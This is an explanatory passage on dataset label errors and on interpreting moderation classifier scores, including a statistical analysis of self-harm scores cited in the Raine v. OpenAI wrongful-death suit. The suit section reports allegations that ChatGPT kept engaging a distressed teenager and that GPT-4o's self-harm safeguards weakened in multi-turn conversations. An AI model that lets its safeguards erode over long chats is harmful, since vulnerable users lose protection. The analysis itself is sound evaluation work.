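Researchers have relabelled ImageNet's validation images several times. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes how five people assessed each label that models had proposed for an image. This left 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and no valid label for the other 3,163. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites another project that relabelled 20,000 of the images and found that about 20% had more than one valid label.

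In the newest full relabelling, Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, and 3.8% of the images show nothing from any ImageNet class. Seven trained annotators chose the labels with suggestions from models, which may have influenced some of their decisions. In the earlier relabelling of 625 classes, annotators also revised some of their labels after rechecking images on which the language model GPT-4o had disagreed with them. In about half of the disputed cases where they had given a single label, they replaced it with GPT-4o's answer or added that answer to it.

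Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new labels to count how often ImageNet's original label was wrong when models contradicted it. All 66 classifiers in the main test contradicted the original label on 1,892 images. Among those with a clear verdict from the annotators, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% were correctly labelled but showed objects from several classes. Only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single object that none of the models recognised.

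The errors could also be found without requiring the models to agree. Guo also ranked the images by the classifiers' average probability for the original label and took the same number from the bottom. 58% of those images had a wrong label. The figures depend on who did the relabelling. By the 2020 labels, 69% of the images that all the classifiers missed had a wrong label, and the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of all images.

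Medical specialists have reviewed some of these conflicts. Werner, Oexle and colleagues looked for wrong labels in 3.5 million images taken by a swallowed camera (*Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data*, 2026). Three gastroenterologists voted on 100 of the most suspect images, and the recorded label was wrong for 78. Of the 70 images labelled normal, 49 showed an abnormality, and of the 30 labelled abnormal, 29 were normal. Correcting or removing suspect training examples raised a new classifier's F1 on the original test set from 53.7% to 71.6%. Two of the three doctors had helped to create the dataset, so they had no obvious reason to find fault with it.

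Yamagishi and colleagues had radiologists review 100 cases where GPT-5.4's labels conflicted with CT-RATE's, excluding lymphadenopathy. The radiologists supported only GPT-5.4 in 72 cases, only CT-RATE in 25 and both in 3. For lymphadenopathy, they supported GPT-5.4 in 91 of the 99 cases where they supported only one label. GPT-5.4 gave yes-or-no answers instead of scores. The radiologists judged both sets of labels against the written reports, so these results don't show which labels match the scans.

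| Cases reviewed | Recorded label wrong |
|---|---|
| ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers got wrong (Guo) | 61% |
| RVL-CDIP pages on which the model's category differed from the label (Larson and Leach) | 38–53% |
| 100 of the most suspect endoscopy images (Werner and colleagues) | 78% |
| Chest CT conflicts, without lymphadenopathy (Yamagishi and colleagues) | 74% |
| Chest CT conflicts about lymphadenopathy (Yamagishi and colleagues) | 92% |

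The studies chose their cases differently, so the table can't be used to rank the datasets by quality. Werner and colleagues took their cases from the 500 most suspect of millions of labels, while Larson and Leach included every disagreement, however slightly the model's score favored a different answer.

A model can also be right in most of its disagreements with the reference labels without being much more accurate overall. GPT-5.4 disagreed with CT-RATE on only 3.6% of labels. Radiologists labelled 100 randomly chosen reports from scratch, and measured against their labels, the average F1 across findings was 95.1% for GPT-5.4 and 93.8% for the original CT-RATE labels. The majority answer of GPT-5.4 and two other language models scored 96.0%.

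## What several label scores say together

Many moderation rules depend on more than one label. A platform may remove images that are both violent and graphic, or hide any post that fits at least one category on its list. Even if each label's score is calibrated, the platform can't calculate the probability of such a combination from the scores alone, because the same scores are compatible with different amounts of overlap between the labels.

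### Two labels

The war film frame scored 0.860 for violence and 0.377 for graphic violence. If 860 of 1,000 frames with this pair of scores are violent and 377 are graphic, then between 237 and 377 frames carry both labels. The overlap is largest if every graphic frame is also violent, and smallest if all 140 non-violent frames are graphic. If the labels are independent among these frames, about 324 carry both (0.860 × 0.377 = 0.324).

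In general, if two labels have probabilities p and q, the probability that both apply lies between p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. The probability that at least one applies lies between the larger of p and q and p + q (or 1, if that is more than 1).

| | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible | If graphic violence is always violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
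| Both labels apply | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| At least one applies | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Under OpenAI's definitions, anything that depicts violence in graphic detail also depicts violence. The last column is therefore correct for this pair, and multiplying the scores gives the wrong answer in both rows.

For most pairs of labels, the definitions don't determine how often both apply, and labels are often dependent because of something the classifier can't detect. Suppose it can't distinguish blood from paint, and half of 100 similar images show a self-inflicted wound, which counts as both violence and self-harm, while the other half show paint. A score of 0.5 for each label is calibrated, and multiplying the scores gives 0.25, but 50 of the 100 images carry both labels. The possible error grows with the number of labels. If ten labels each have a probability of 0.9, the probability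 that all ten apply is 0.35 under independence, but it could be anything from 0 to 0.9. Cheng and Vasconcelos's image searches relied on the same kind of multiplication.

A developer who needs the probability of a combination of labels can treat the combination as its own label and calibrate its score on held-out data. Kuleshov and Liang (2015), in *Calibrated Structured Prediction*, take this approach to outputs with many parts, such as transcripts and diagnoses, recalibrating the probabilities of chosen events instead of every possible output.

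### Nested categories

A subcategory can't be more probable than the category that contains it. Developers can check whether scores follow this rule on any input, without labelled data. By OpenAI's definitions, five of the thirteen moderation categories are subcategories of others: graphic violence, threatening harassment, threatening hate, violent illicit content and sexual content involving minors. In the war film output, four of the five score below their parent categories, but threatening harassment scores 0.0022 and harassment scores 0.0012.

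Those two numbers contradict each other if they are read as probabilities for this frame, but both are tiny, and no sensible threshold would separate them. OpenAI also lists both categories as text-only, and the input was an image. According to the guide, the model returns 0 for text-only categories when it receives only an image, but the guide's own sample output contradicts this. The two scores probably reflect what the network computes when it has no relevant input, so they are poor evidence about how it scores harassing text.

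A reversal between larger scores would matter more, and calibration tests on single labels can miss it. Suppose two kinds of post are equally common. Harassment applies to 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second, but the classifier gives both kinds 0.5 for harassment. Threatening harassment applies to 70% of the first kind and none of the second, and the classifier gives them 0.7 and 0. Both labels are calibrated, because half of the posts scored 0.5 for harassment are harassment, and 70% of those scored 0.7 for threatening harassment are threatening harassment. But posts of the first kind score 0.2 higher for the subcategory than for its parent, so at least one of the two scores is wrong for these posts, though the comparison doesn't show which.

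A classifier can rule out reversals by estimating the probability of the subcategory given the parent, then multiplying it by the parent's score. For the war film, the two scores imply that a violent frame of this kind has a 0.377 / 0.860 = 44% chance of being graphic.

Flags can look inconsistent even when the scores are consistent. With a threshold of 0.9 for violence and 0.3 for graphic violence, a frame could be flagged as graphic violence but not as violence. A platform might reasonably choose both thresholds if it considers missing gore much worse than missing violence.

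### How flags add up

Suppose a service has 13 labels, each of which wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless inputs with at least one flag is

1 − 0.99^13 = 0.12.

Suppose each of 13 labels wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. The share flagged by at least one label would be 1% if all the labels made their mistakes on the same inputs, and 13% if no two labels did. Real errors probably overlap somewhat, since several labels might wrongly flag the same report on a boxing match. Guaranteeing a total of at most 1% whatever the overlap would require each label to wrongly flag no more than 0.077% of harmless inputs.

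In Markov and colleagues' random sample of OpenAI's traffic, 3.4% of texts had at least one harm label. If a service flagged all of those and 12% of the rest, only about 22% of the flagged texts would be harmful, even though each label's false-alarm rate looks low.

Small risks add up in the same way when no label is flagged. If a post has a probability of 0.05 for each of 13 labels, a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing. But if the labels are independent, the chance that the post breaks at least one rule is 49%. A tool that takes the highest score as the overall risk, as Mozilla.ai's does, would report 5%, which is the lowest the risk could be.

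### Tuning thresholds for one decision

A platform that makes a single decision from many labels can choose the thresholds together. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) studies platforms that buy scores for many narrow labels and combine the flags with their own rule. For example, a children's platform might remove an image if it shows children and either weapons or physical violence.

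Son and colleagues' method looks for thresholds that give the highest recall for the final decision while keeping its precision above a target. A flag jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold, so ordinary gradient-based training can't adjust the threshold. They replace the jump with a smooth curve when calculating how to move each threshold, so only inputs that score near a threshold affect it. They first convert each label's scores to ranks, so the method doesn't need calibrated scores.

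The test used a Korean hate speech dataset with nine labels, and a text was filtered out if any label was flagged. The table gives each approach's recall in percent.

| Approach | Precision target 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 for every label | 90.7 | target missed | target missed |
| Thresholds chosen label by label | 67.3 | 48.8 | 32.2 |
| Thresholds chosen jointly | 94.1 | 84.9 | 74.5 |
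| Separate classifier trained for this decision | 90.7 | 86.9 | 78.6 |

Choosing a threshold for each label separately probably works badly because it counts some harmless mistakes as errors. For example, if a racist text is wrongly flagged as sexist, filtering it out is still correct. Requiring 95% precision from every label therefore sets the thresholds higher than necessary for the final decision.

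Son and colleagues also tested the opposite rule, which lets a text skip human review only if no label is flagged. At 95% precision, joint tuning and the separate classifier each cleared 17% of the harmless texts. Neither simpler approach reached that precision.

They appear to have measured recall on the same texts they used to choose the thresholds, which would favour methods that tune nine thresholds at once. They also tested the method on 23,596 samples that professional moderators had labelled for Azar, a social app. At 98.5% precision, its recall was 6.5% higher in relative terms than with thresholds set by the company's experts. The experts' thresholds are a more realistic comparison than a threshold of 0.5 for every label.

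### Confidence in a whole label set

A hospital that wants to process some records automatically needs the probability that *all* of a record's codes are right. The usual estimate multiplies the probabilities of the individual decisions, for absent codes as well as present ones. If a classifier gives each decision on 103 news topics a probability of 99%, the product is 0.36. At 99.9% for each of 8,930 medical codes, it is 0.00013. Even if that figure were correct, only about one record in 7,600 would be fully correct, so checking the estimate would take a very large labelled sample.

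The product can be tested on shorter label lists. In *Learning to Calibrate and Rerank Multi-label Predictions*, Li, Pavlu and colleagues (2019) calibrated each label with isotonic regression, then multiplied the calibrated scores. On WISE, a collection of articles with 203 labels, sets with a product around 0.7 were completely correct only 58% of the time. At that product, sets with one label were right about 80% of the time, and sets with two labels 54% of the time. Empty sets were never right, because every article has at least one label.

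Li and colleagues therefore trained a second model, made of many small decision trees, to predict whether a whole set is correct. Its inputs are the product, the number of labels, how common the combination was in the training data, and which labels it contains. It can learn, for example, that a set with two incompatible labels is always wrong. They trained it on data that had not been used for the classifier or the label calibration.

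They measured each method's error as the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct set and 0 otherwise. On WISE, the raw product had an error of 0.252, slightly worse than the 0.249 from giving every set a confidence equal to the overall accuracy. Isotonic regression on the product reduced the error to 0.234, and the second model reduced it to 0.147. The second model had the lowest error on five of the six datasets.

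The new confidence can also change which set the system chooses. For one photograph, the product was 0.70 for "person, remote, toothbrush" and 0.24 for "person, remote", the correct set. The second model gave them 0.16 and 0.18, which put the correct set first. Choosing among the top candidates by the new confidence raised the share of fully correct sets from 52.9% to 60.5% on WISE, but only from 34.7% to 35.9% on MS-COCO.

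Li and colleagues left out datasets with extremely many labels, where a classifier would rarely predict the whole label set correctly. With 8,930 codes, it is more practical to calibrate the probability of an easier event, such as the five highest-scoring codes all being correct.

### Guaranteed error rates for label sets

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the average error below a target, without estimating the probability of any particular set. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) applies this to the share of an input's true labels that the predicted set leaves out. If an image has three true labels and the set contains two of them, that share is 1/3.

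If the target is 10% and there are 999 labelled images, the method takes the highest threshold at which the shares of labels missed on each image add up to no more than 99. Even if the set for a new image misses all its labels, the total over all 1,000 images is at most 100, an average of 10%. The new image is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000, so its expected share of missed labels is at most 10%.

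The argument works without calibrated scores or independent labels, though poor scores lead to larger sets. It requires that the missed share never rises as the set grows, and that the labelled images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. Random draws from the same stream meet this condition, but a change in traffic can break it, just as it can break calibration. On MS-COCO, with 4,000 labelled images and a target of 10%, the average missed share over 1,000 random splits was 9.96%.

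The guarantee covers the average input, so the missed share can be much higher on hard inputs. *ReCIRC* (Resende, Graziadei and colleagues, 2026) sorted RCV1 news stories into ten groups by how uncertain the classifier's scores were. With a single threshold and a target of 10%, the average missed share was 9.9%, but in the worst group it was 17.2%. Their method trains another model to predict how each story's missed share depends on the threshold, and gives uncertain stories a lower threshold. The worst group's missed share fell to 11.4%, but the average set grew from 5.0 topics to 15.4. Stories in Li and colleagues' sample of RCV1 have 3.2 topics on average, so about twelve of the fifteen topics in an average set would be wrong.

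Limiting missed labels therefore doesn't limit false alarms. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (2022) bounds the number of wrong labels in a set instead. *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach* (Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry, 2025) applies a conformal method to each label separately to classify toxic comments. But the guarantees then hold for each label on its own, and the errors add up across labels as false alarms do. *Multi-label Classification under Uncertainty* (2023) uses a hierarchy of labels to limit the chance of making any error.

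A method can also return a list of whole label sets that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. This accounts for how labels interact, but 13 labels already allow 8,192 sets and 80 labels allow about 10^24. *Efficient Confidence Set Enumeration for Multi-label Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Capelli and Lagniez, 2026) describes computing such lists as prohibitively complex in the general case.

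Rare labels cause a different problem. In Resende and colleagues' version of the missed share, an input with no labels counts as 0. If 3.4% of texts carry a harm label, a moderation system that never flags anything has an average missed share of at most 3.4%, which is within a 10% target. The conformal method would then accept a threshold that flags nothing. A platform can avoid this by choosing the threshold using only texts that carry at least one harm label, so that the 10% target applies to harmful texts.

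## What a reported score can support in a safety decision

People outside a company seldom see a classifier's full output, so they must judge it from a few summary figures. The lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI* depends partly on such figures. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August, and their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) includes counts of scores from OpenAI's moderation system.

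### The figures in the complaint

The Raines allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. By their count, the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation service scored the last image Adam uploaded, hours before his death, at 0% for self-harm. They argue that OpenAI tracked the crisis as it happened and never stopped a conversation.

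The Raines don't explain in their complaint how they obtained the scores. They describe them as records that OpenAI's systems made at the time, but they attribute the image's score to the Moderation API, which any developer can call. If the family's lawyers ran the chats through that service afterwards, the scores are what the classifier returned then, which may differ from what OpenAI had on file before Adam's death. The Raines also don't specify whether the 377 messages include ChatGPT's replies, which matters because OpenAI warns developers that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

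In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). It also said that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected to OpenAI's argument that Adam had broken its terms of use. In its public statement *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The statement doesn't address the score counts. The referrals help both sides, since ChatGPT would hardly have made them without some sign of distress.

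The case remains open. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The coordination order, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), includes the Raine suit. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes four more private suits, which an advocacy group filed on October 14 and expects to be added to the coordinated cases. Eight state attorneys general announced their own suits the same day. In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight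 to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

### What the counts mean under each reading

If the scores are calibrated probabilities for messages like these, the counts give a range for the expected number of messages that contained self-harm content. The 23 highest scores lie between 0.9 and 1, another 158 lie between 0.5 and 0.9, and the other 196 are at or below 0.5. The lowest possible scores add up to 23 × 0.9 + 158 × 0.5, or about 100 messages, and the highest add up to 23 + 158 × 0.9 + 196 × 0.5, or about 263. This range holds even if the errors are related.

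The range would be lower if OpenAI had calibrated the scores on data with more self-harm content than the traffic it was scoring. But an account with hundreds of flags probably has far more such content than average traffic, which would raise the range. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without reading the messages.

A score of 0.95 in OpenAI's broadest self-harm category also doesn't imply a 95% chance that the writer is in danger, because the category covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts acts of self-harm, which can include a film scene as well as a cry for help. OpenAI has two other self-harm categories, one for messages in which the speaker expresses an intention to self-harm or describes doing so, and one for instructions and encouragement. The complaint gives its counts only for "self-harm content". Separate counts for intent in Adam's messages and for instructions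 in ChatGPT's replies would be more relevant to the family's claims.

Used to rank messages, the scores identify the 23 that a reviewer should have read first. Judging how unusual the account was would require counts for other accounts. The number of flags also depends on how much Adam used the service. According to the complaint, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If each chat was one message, 20 flags a week in April is about 1% of 2,100 messages. Two or three flags a week at three dozen messages a day is also about 1%, so the flags may have risen roughly in line with his use.

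A flag rate of 1% is about ten times the share of self-harm texts that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic in 2022 (0.09%). But a heavy user also gets more false flags. If the system wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, someone who sent 2,100 harmless messages a week would get 21 false flags. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, they would get about one every five weeks. OpenAI's developer guide gives no false-alarm rate, so a reader can't tell from the number of flags alone which case is closer to the truth.

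If each score is the share of people in some group who would apply the label, at least nine in ten of them would call each of the 23 highest-scoring messages self-harm content. OpenAI doesn't describe its scores this way or name a group. But the transcripts exist, so a panel of clinicians could rate the messages without seeing the scores, and the parties could compare the votes with the score for each message.

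### Many flags on one account

Several flags on one account are much better evidence than one flag, because most accidental flags don't recur. Suppose that one of 1,000 users is at serious risk, two others often write about suicide for another reason, such as a novel, and the remaining 997 fit neither description. In a given week, the system flags each of the first three users with probability 0.5 and each of the other 997 with probability 0.01.

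On average, the system flags about 11.5 users in one week, of whom 0.5 (4%) are at risk. If reviewers look only at users flagged in both of two given weeks, they can expect 0.85 users, of whom 0.25 (29%) are at risk. Requiring the second flag therefore makes the share of users at risk about seven times as high and reduces the number of people to review.

More weeks of flags barely help. If a user is flagged in all of five given weeks, the probability that they are at risk is 33%, because the only users left are the one at risk and the two writers, and more flags don't distinguish them. Someone who treated each week as independent evidence would multiply the odds by about 45 every time and conclude after five weeks that the probability was above 99.99%. Repeated flags are a good reason to start a review but a poor substitute for one, because a person who reads the messages can usually tell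 a novelist from someone in distress.

Multiplying the message scores fails for the same reason. If 181 flags each have at least an even chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 181 are wrong is less than 1 in 10^54. But the classifier may have made the same error on one idiom or one long role-play 181 times. Without independence, the scores guarantee only that the chance of at least one correct flag is no lower than the highest single score, which is above 0.9 here.

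OpenAI says developers can use its moderation service to intervene with accounts that submit flagged content. A developer who checks messages one at a time has to keep the account's history and decide how many flags should prompt a review. The complaint alleges that OpenAI could already analyse whole conversations for signs such as growing isolation. If so, what OpenAI did about those signs matters more than the score of any one message.

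### What 99.8% accuracy can hide

The Raines also cite OpenAI's documentation for the claim that its moderation service can detect self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy". Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions not to flag harmless messages. For a rare label, nearly all decisions are easy ones of this kind.

In OpenAI's 2022 sample, 0.09% of texts contained self-harm content, or 90 in 100,000. A system that never flags anything would make 90 errors on 100,000 such texts, so it would be 99.91% accurate. A system with 99.8% accuracy would make 200 errors. The table shows how much such systems can differ.

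| System | Self-harm texts found, of 90 | Harmless texts flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 99.91% | undefined | 0% |
| Finds every case | 90 | 200 | 99.8% | 31% | 100% |
| Finds half | 45 | 155 | 99.8% | 22.5% | 50% |
| Finds none | 0 | 110 | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |

The system that finds every case has 100% recall, but only 90 of its 290 flags are right, so its precision is 31%. Both figures apply to one label at one threshold. Raising the threshold usually raises precision and never raises recall. A company can therefore quote a high precision at one threshold and a high recall at another, although no single threshold achieves both.

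The 99.8% would be much more impressive on a test set in which half of the texts contain self-harm content, because two errors in 1,000 texts would mean a recall of at least 99.6%. But if that system were wrong on 0.2% of harmless texts and 0.2% of self-harm texts, its precision on OpenAI's 2022 traffic would still be only 31%. The words "up to" make the figure harder to use, since they suggest it is the best result from several tests or settings.

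The form of the test can change a result as much as its base rate. The complaint cites OpenAI's report on GPT-5, which gives GPT-4o, the model Adam used, a 100% success rate on "self-harm/instructions" in what appear to be single-prompt tests. In conversations of several turns, the rate was 73.5%. These figures measure the chat model's behaviour, not the moderation classifier's. The complaint also quotes a post from the day of the original suit, in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. A classifier tested on isolated messages could have a similar weakness if the meaning of a message depends on earlier ones.

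### Scores near zero

The 0% for the final image is the clearest example of this problem. OpenAI lists self-harm as a category that accepts images, so the score can't be the automatic zero that the service is supposed to return for text-only categories. It may have been rounded. The war film frame's self-harm score of 0.0011 would round to 0%, but it means about one chance in 900 if it is a probability.

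A near-zero score can be correct for the label and still lead to the wrong safety decision. An image that doesn't depict an act of self-harm may fall outside the category's definition but still alarm anyone who has read the preceding conversation. If the moderation service scored the image alone, it lacked that context. ChatGPT had it, and the Raines allege that its reply acknowledged what the image was for. If so, a platform that relied on the classifier's score would have ignored a warning that was evident in its own chatbot's reply.

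Low scores need checking as much as high ones because recall depends on them. Suppose a service handles a million messages a month, and its staff label a random sample from each range of scores.

| Score range | Messages | Labelled sample | Sample with the label | Estimated messages with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1 | 300 | 200 | 170 | 255 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 900 | 200 | 90 | 405 |
| 0.01 to 0.3 | 13,800 | 500 | 10 | 276 |
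| Below 0.01 | 985,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 197 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the service flags 1,200 messages, and about 660 of them carry the label, so precision is 55%. The estimated total is 1,133 messages with the label, so recall is 58%. But the estimate for the lowest score range rests on two messages. The usual 95% interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so that score range could hold from 24 to 710 messages with the label, and recall could be anywhere from 40% to 69%. Staff who review only the flagged messages can measure precision but not recall.

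The lowest score range takes more than 90% of the labelling effort in this example. Sampling low-scoring messages from accounts that already have several flags requires less labelling. If the label applies to one in 20 of those messages, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing at least one. The result wouldn't apply to other accounts, but this check would catch the kind of failure that the Raines allege.

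### Probability and severity

Unlike OpenAI's scores, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety scores measure how serious the content is. The service rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a scale from 0 to 7, but by default reports only the levels 0, 2, 4 and 6. These levels don't show how certain the classifier was, so a rating of 4 could reflect high confidence in that level or uncertainty between 2 and 6.

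A safety decision needs both probability and severity. Suppose one message has a 95% chance of being a mild insult, and missing an insult causes 1 unit of harm. Another has a 10% chance of expressing suicidal intent, and missing that causes 100 units. The expected harm from ignoring the first message is 0.95 and from ignoring the second is 10, so a reviewer should read the second message first, despite its much lower score. This is the cost rule with a different amount of harm for each kind of miss.

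Mozilla.ai's tool takes the highest category score as the overall risk, which ignores severity. A boxing report that scores 0.6 for violence would outrank a message that scores 0.4 for suicidal intent. The tool's documentation also calls the scores calibrated, a claim that needs evidence from a check against labelled data.

### What EU rules require

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires most providers of online intermediary services to publish a content moderation report at least once a year, though small companies are generally exempt. Under Article 15, a provider that uses automated moderation must describe it, specify its purposes and any safeguards, and give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Under Article 42, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break the accuracy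 indicators down by official EU language. A 2024 regulation introduced standard templates for the reports.

The breakdown by language is useful because an average can hide the fact that a classifier works well in English but badly in Maltese. But the Act doesn't define accuracy or rate of error, and the choice of definition can greatly change the result. Suppose a platform automatically removes 1,000 of a million posts, reverses 50 of those removals on appeal and overlooks 4,000 other posts that break its rules. Its error rate is 5% if it counts reversed removals as a share of all removals, or 0.4% if it counts both reversed removals and overlooked posts as a share of all posts. It has also missed 81% of the posts that broke its rules, but the Act doesn't require it to report that figure.

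Reversals on appeal are a weak measure of error because many users don't appeal. The Act also defines content moderation as dealing with material that a service's users provide, which seems to exclude a chatbot's own replies.

### What a usable report contains

A developer, regulator or court could interpret a score with a short report on each label. It would contain:

- The definition that annotators applied, including whether the label describes the content or the writer's intentions.
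- The model version and the date on which it scored the inputs. In the Raine case, these would help to show whether the scores existed before Adam's death.
- The threshold for each label. The 196 flagged messages with scores of 50% or less suggest that the threshold for self-harm was below 0.5, but the complaint doesn't state it.
- The base rate of the test data and how the developer collected them, so that a reader can adjust the figures to a stream where the label is rarer or more common.
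- Precision and recall for the label at that threshold, with margins of error.
- The observed frequency of the label in each range of scores, including the lowest, with the number of inputs behind it.
- Rater agreement on the label. If clinicians disagree about which messages express suicidal intent as often as OpenAI's experts disagreed about ChatGPT's replies, some of a classifier's apparent errors are disputes about the label. A report should give the split of votes on flagged and unflagged messages separately, because agreement that a greeting is harmless is easy to reach and would raise the overall figure.
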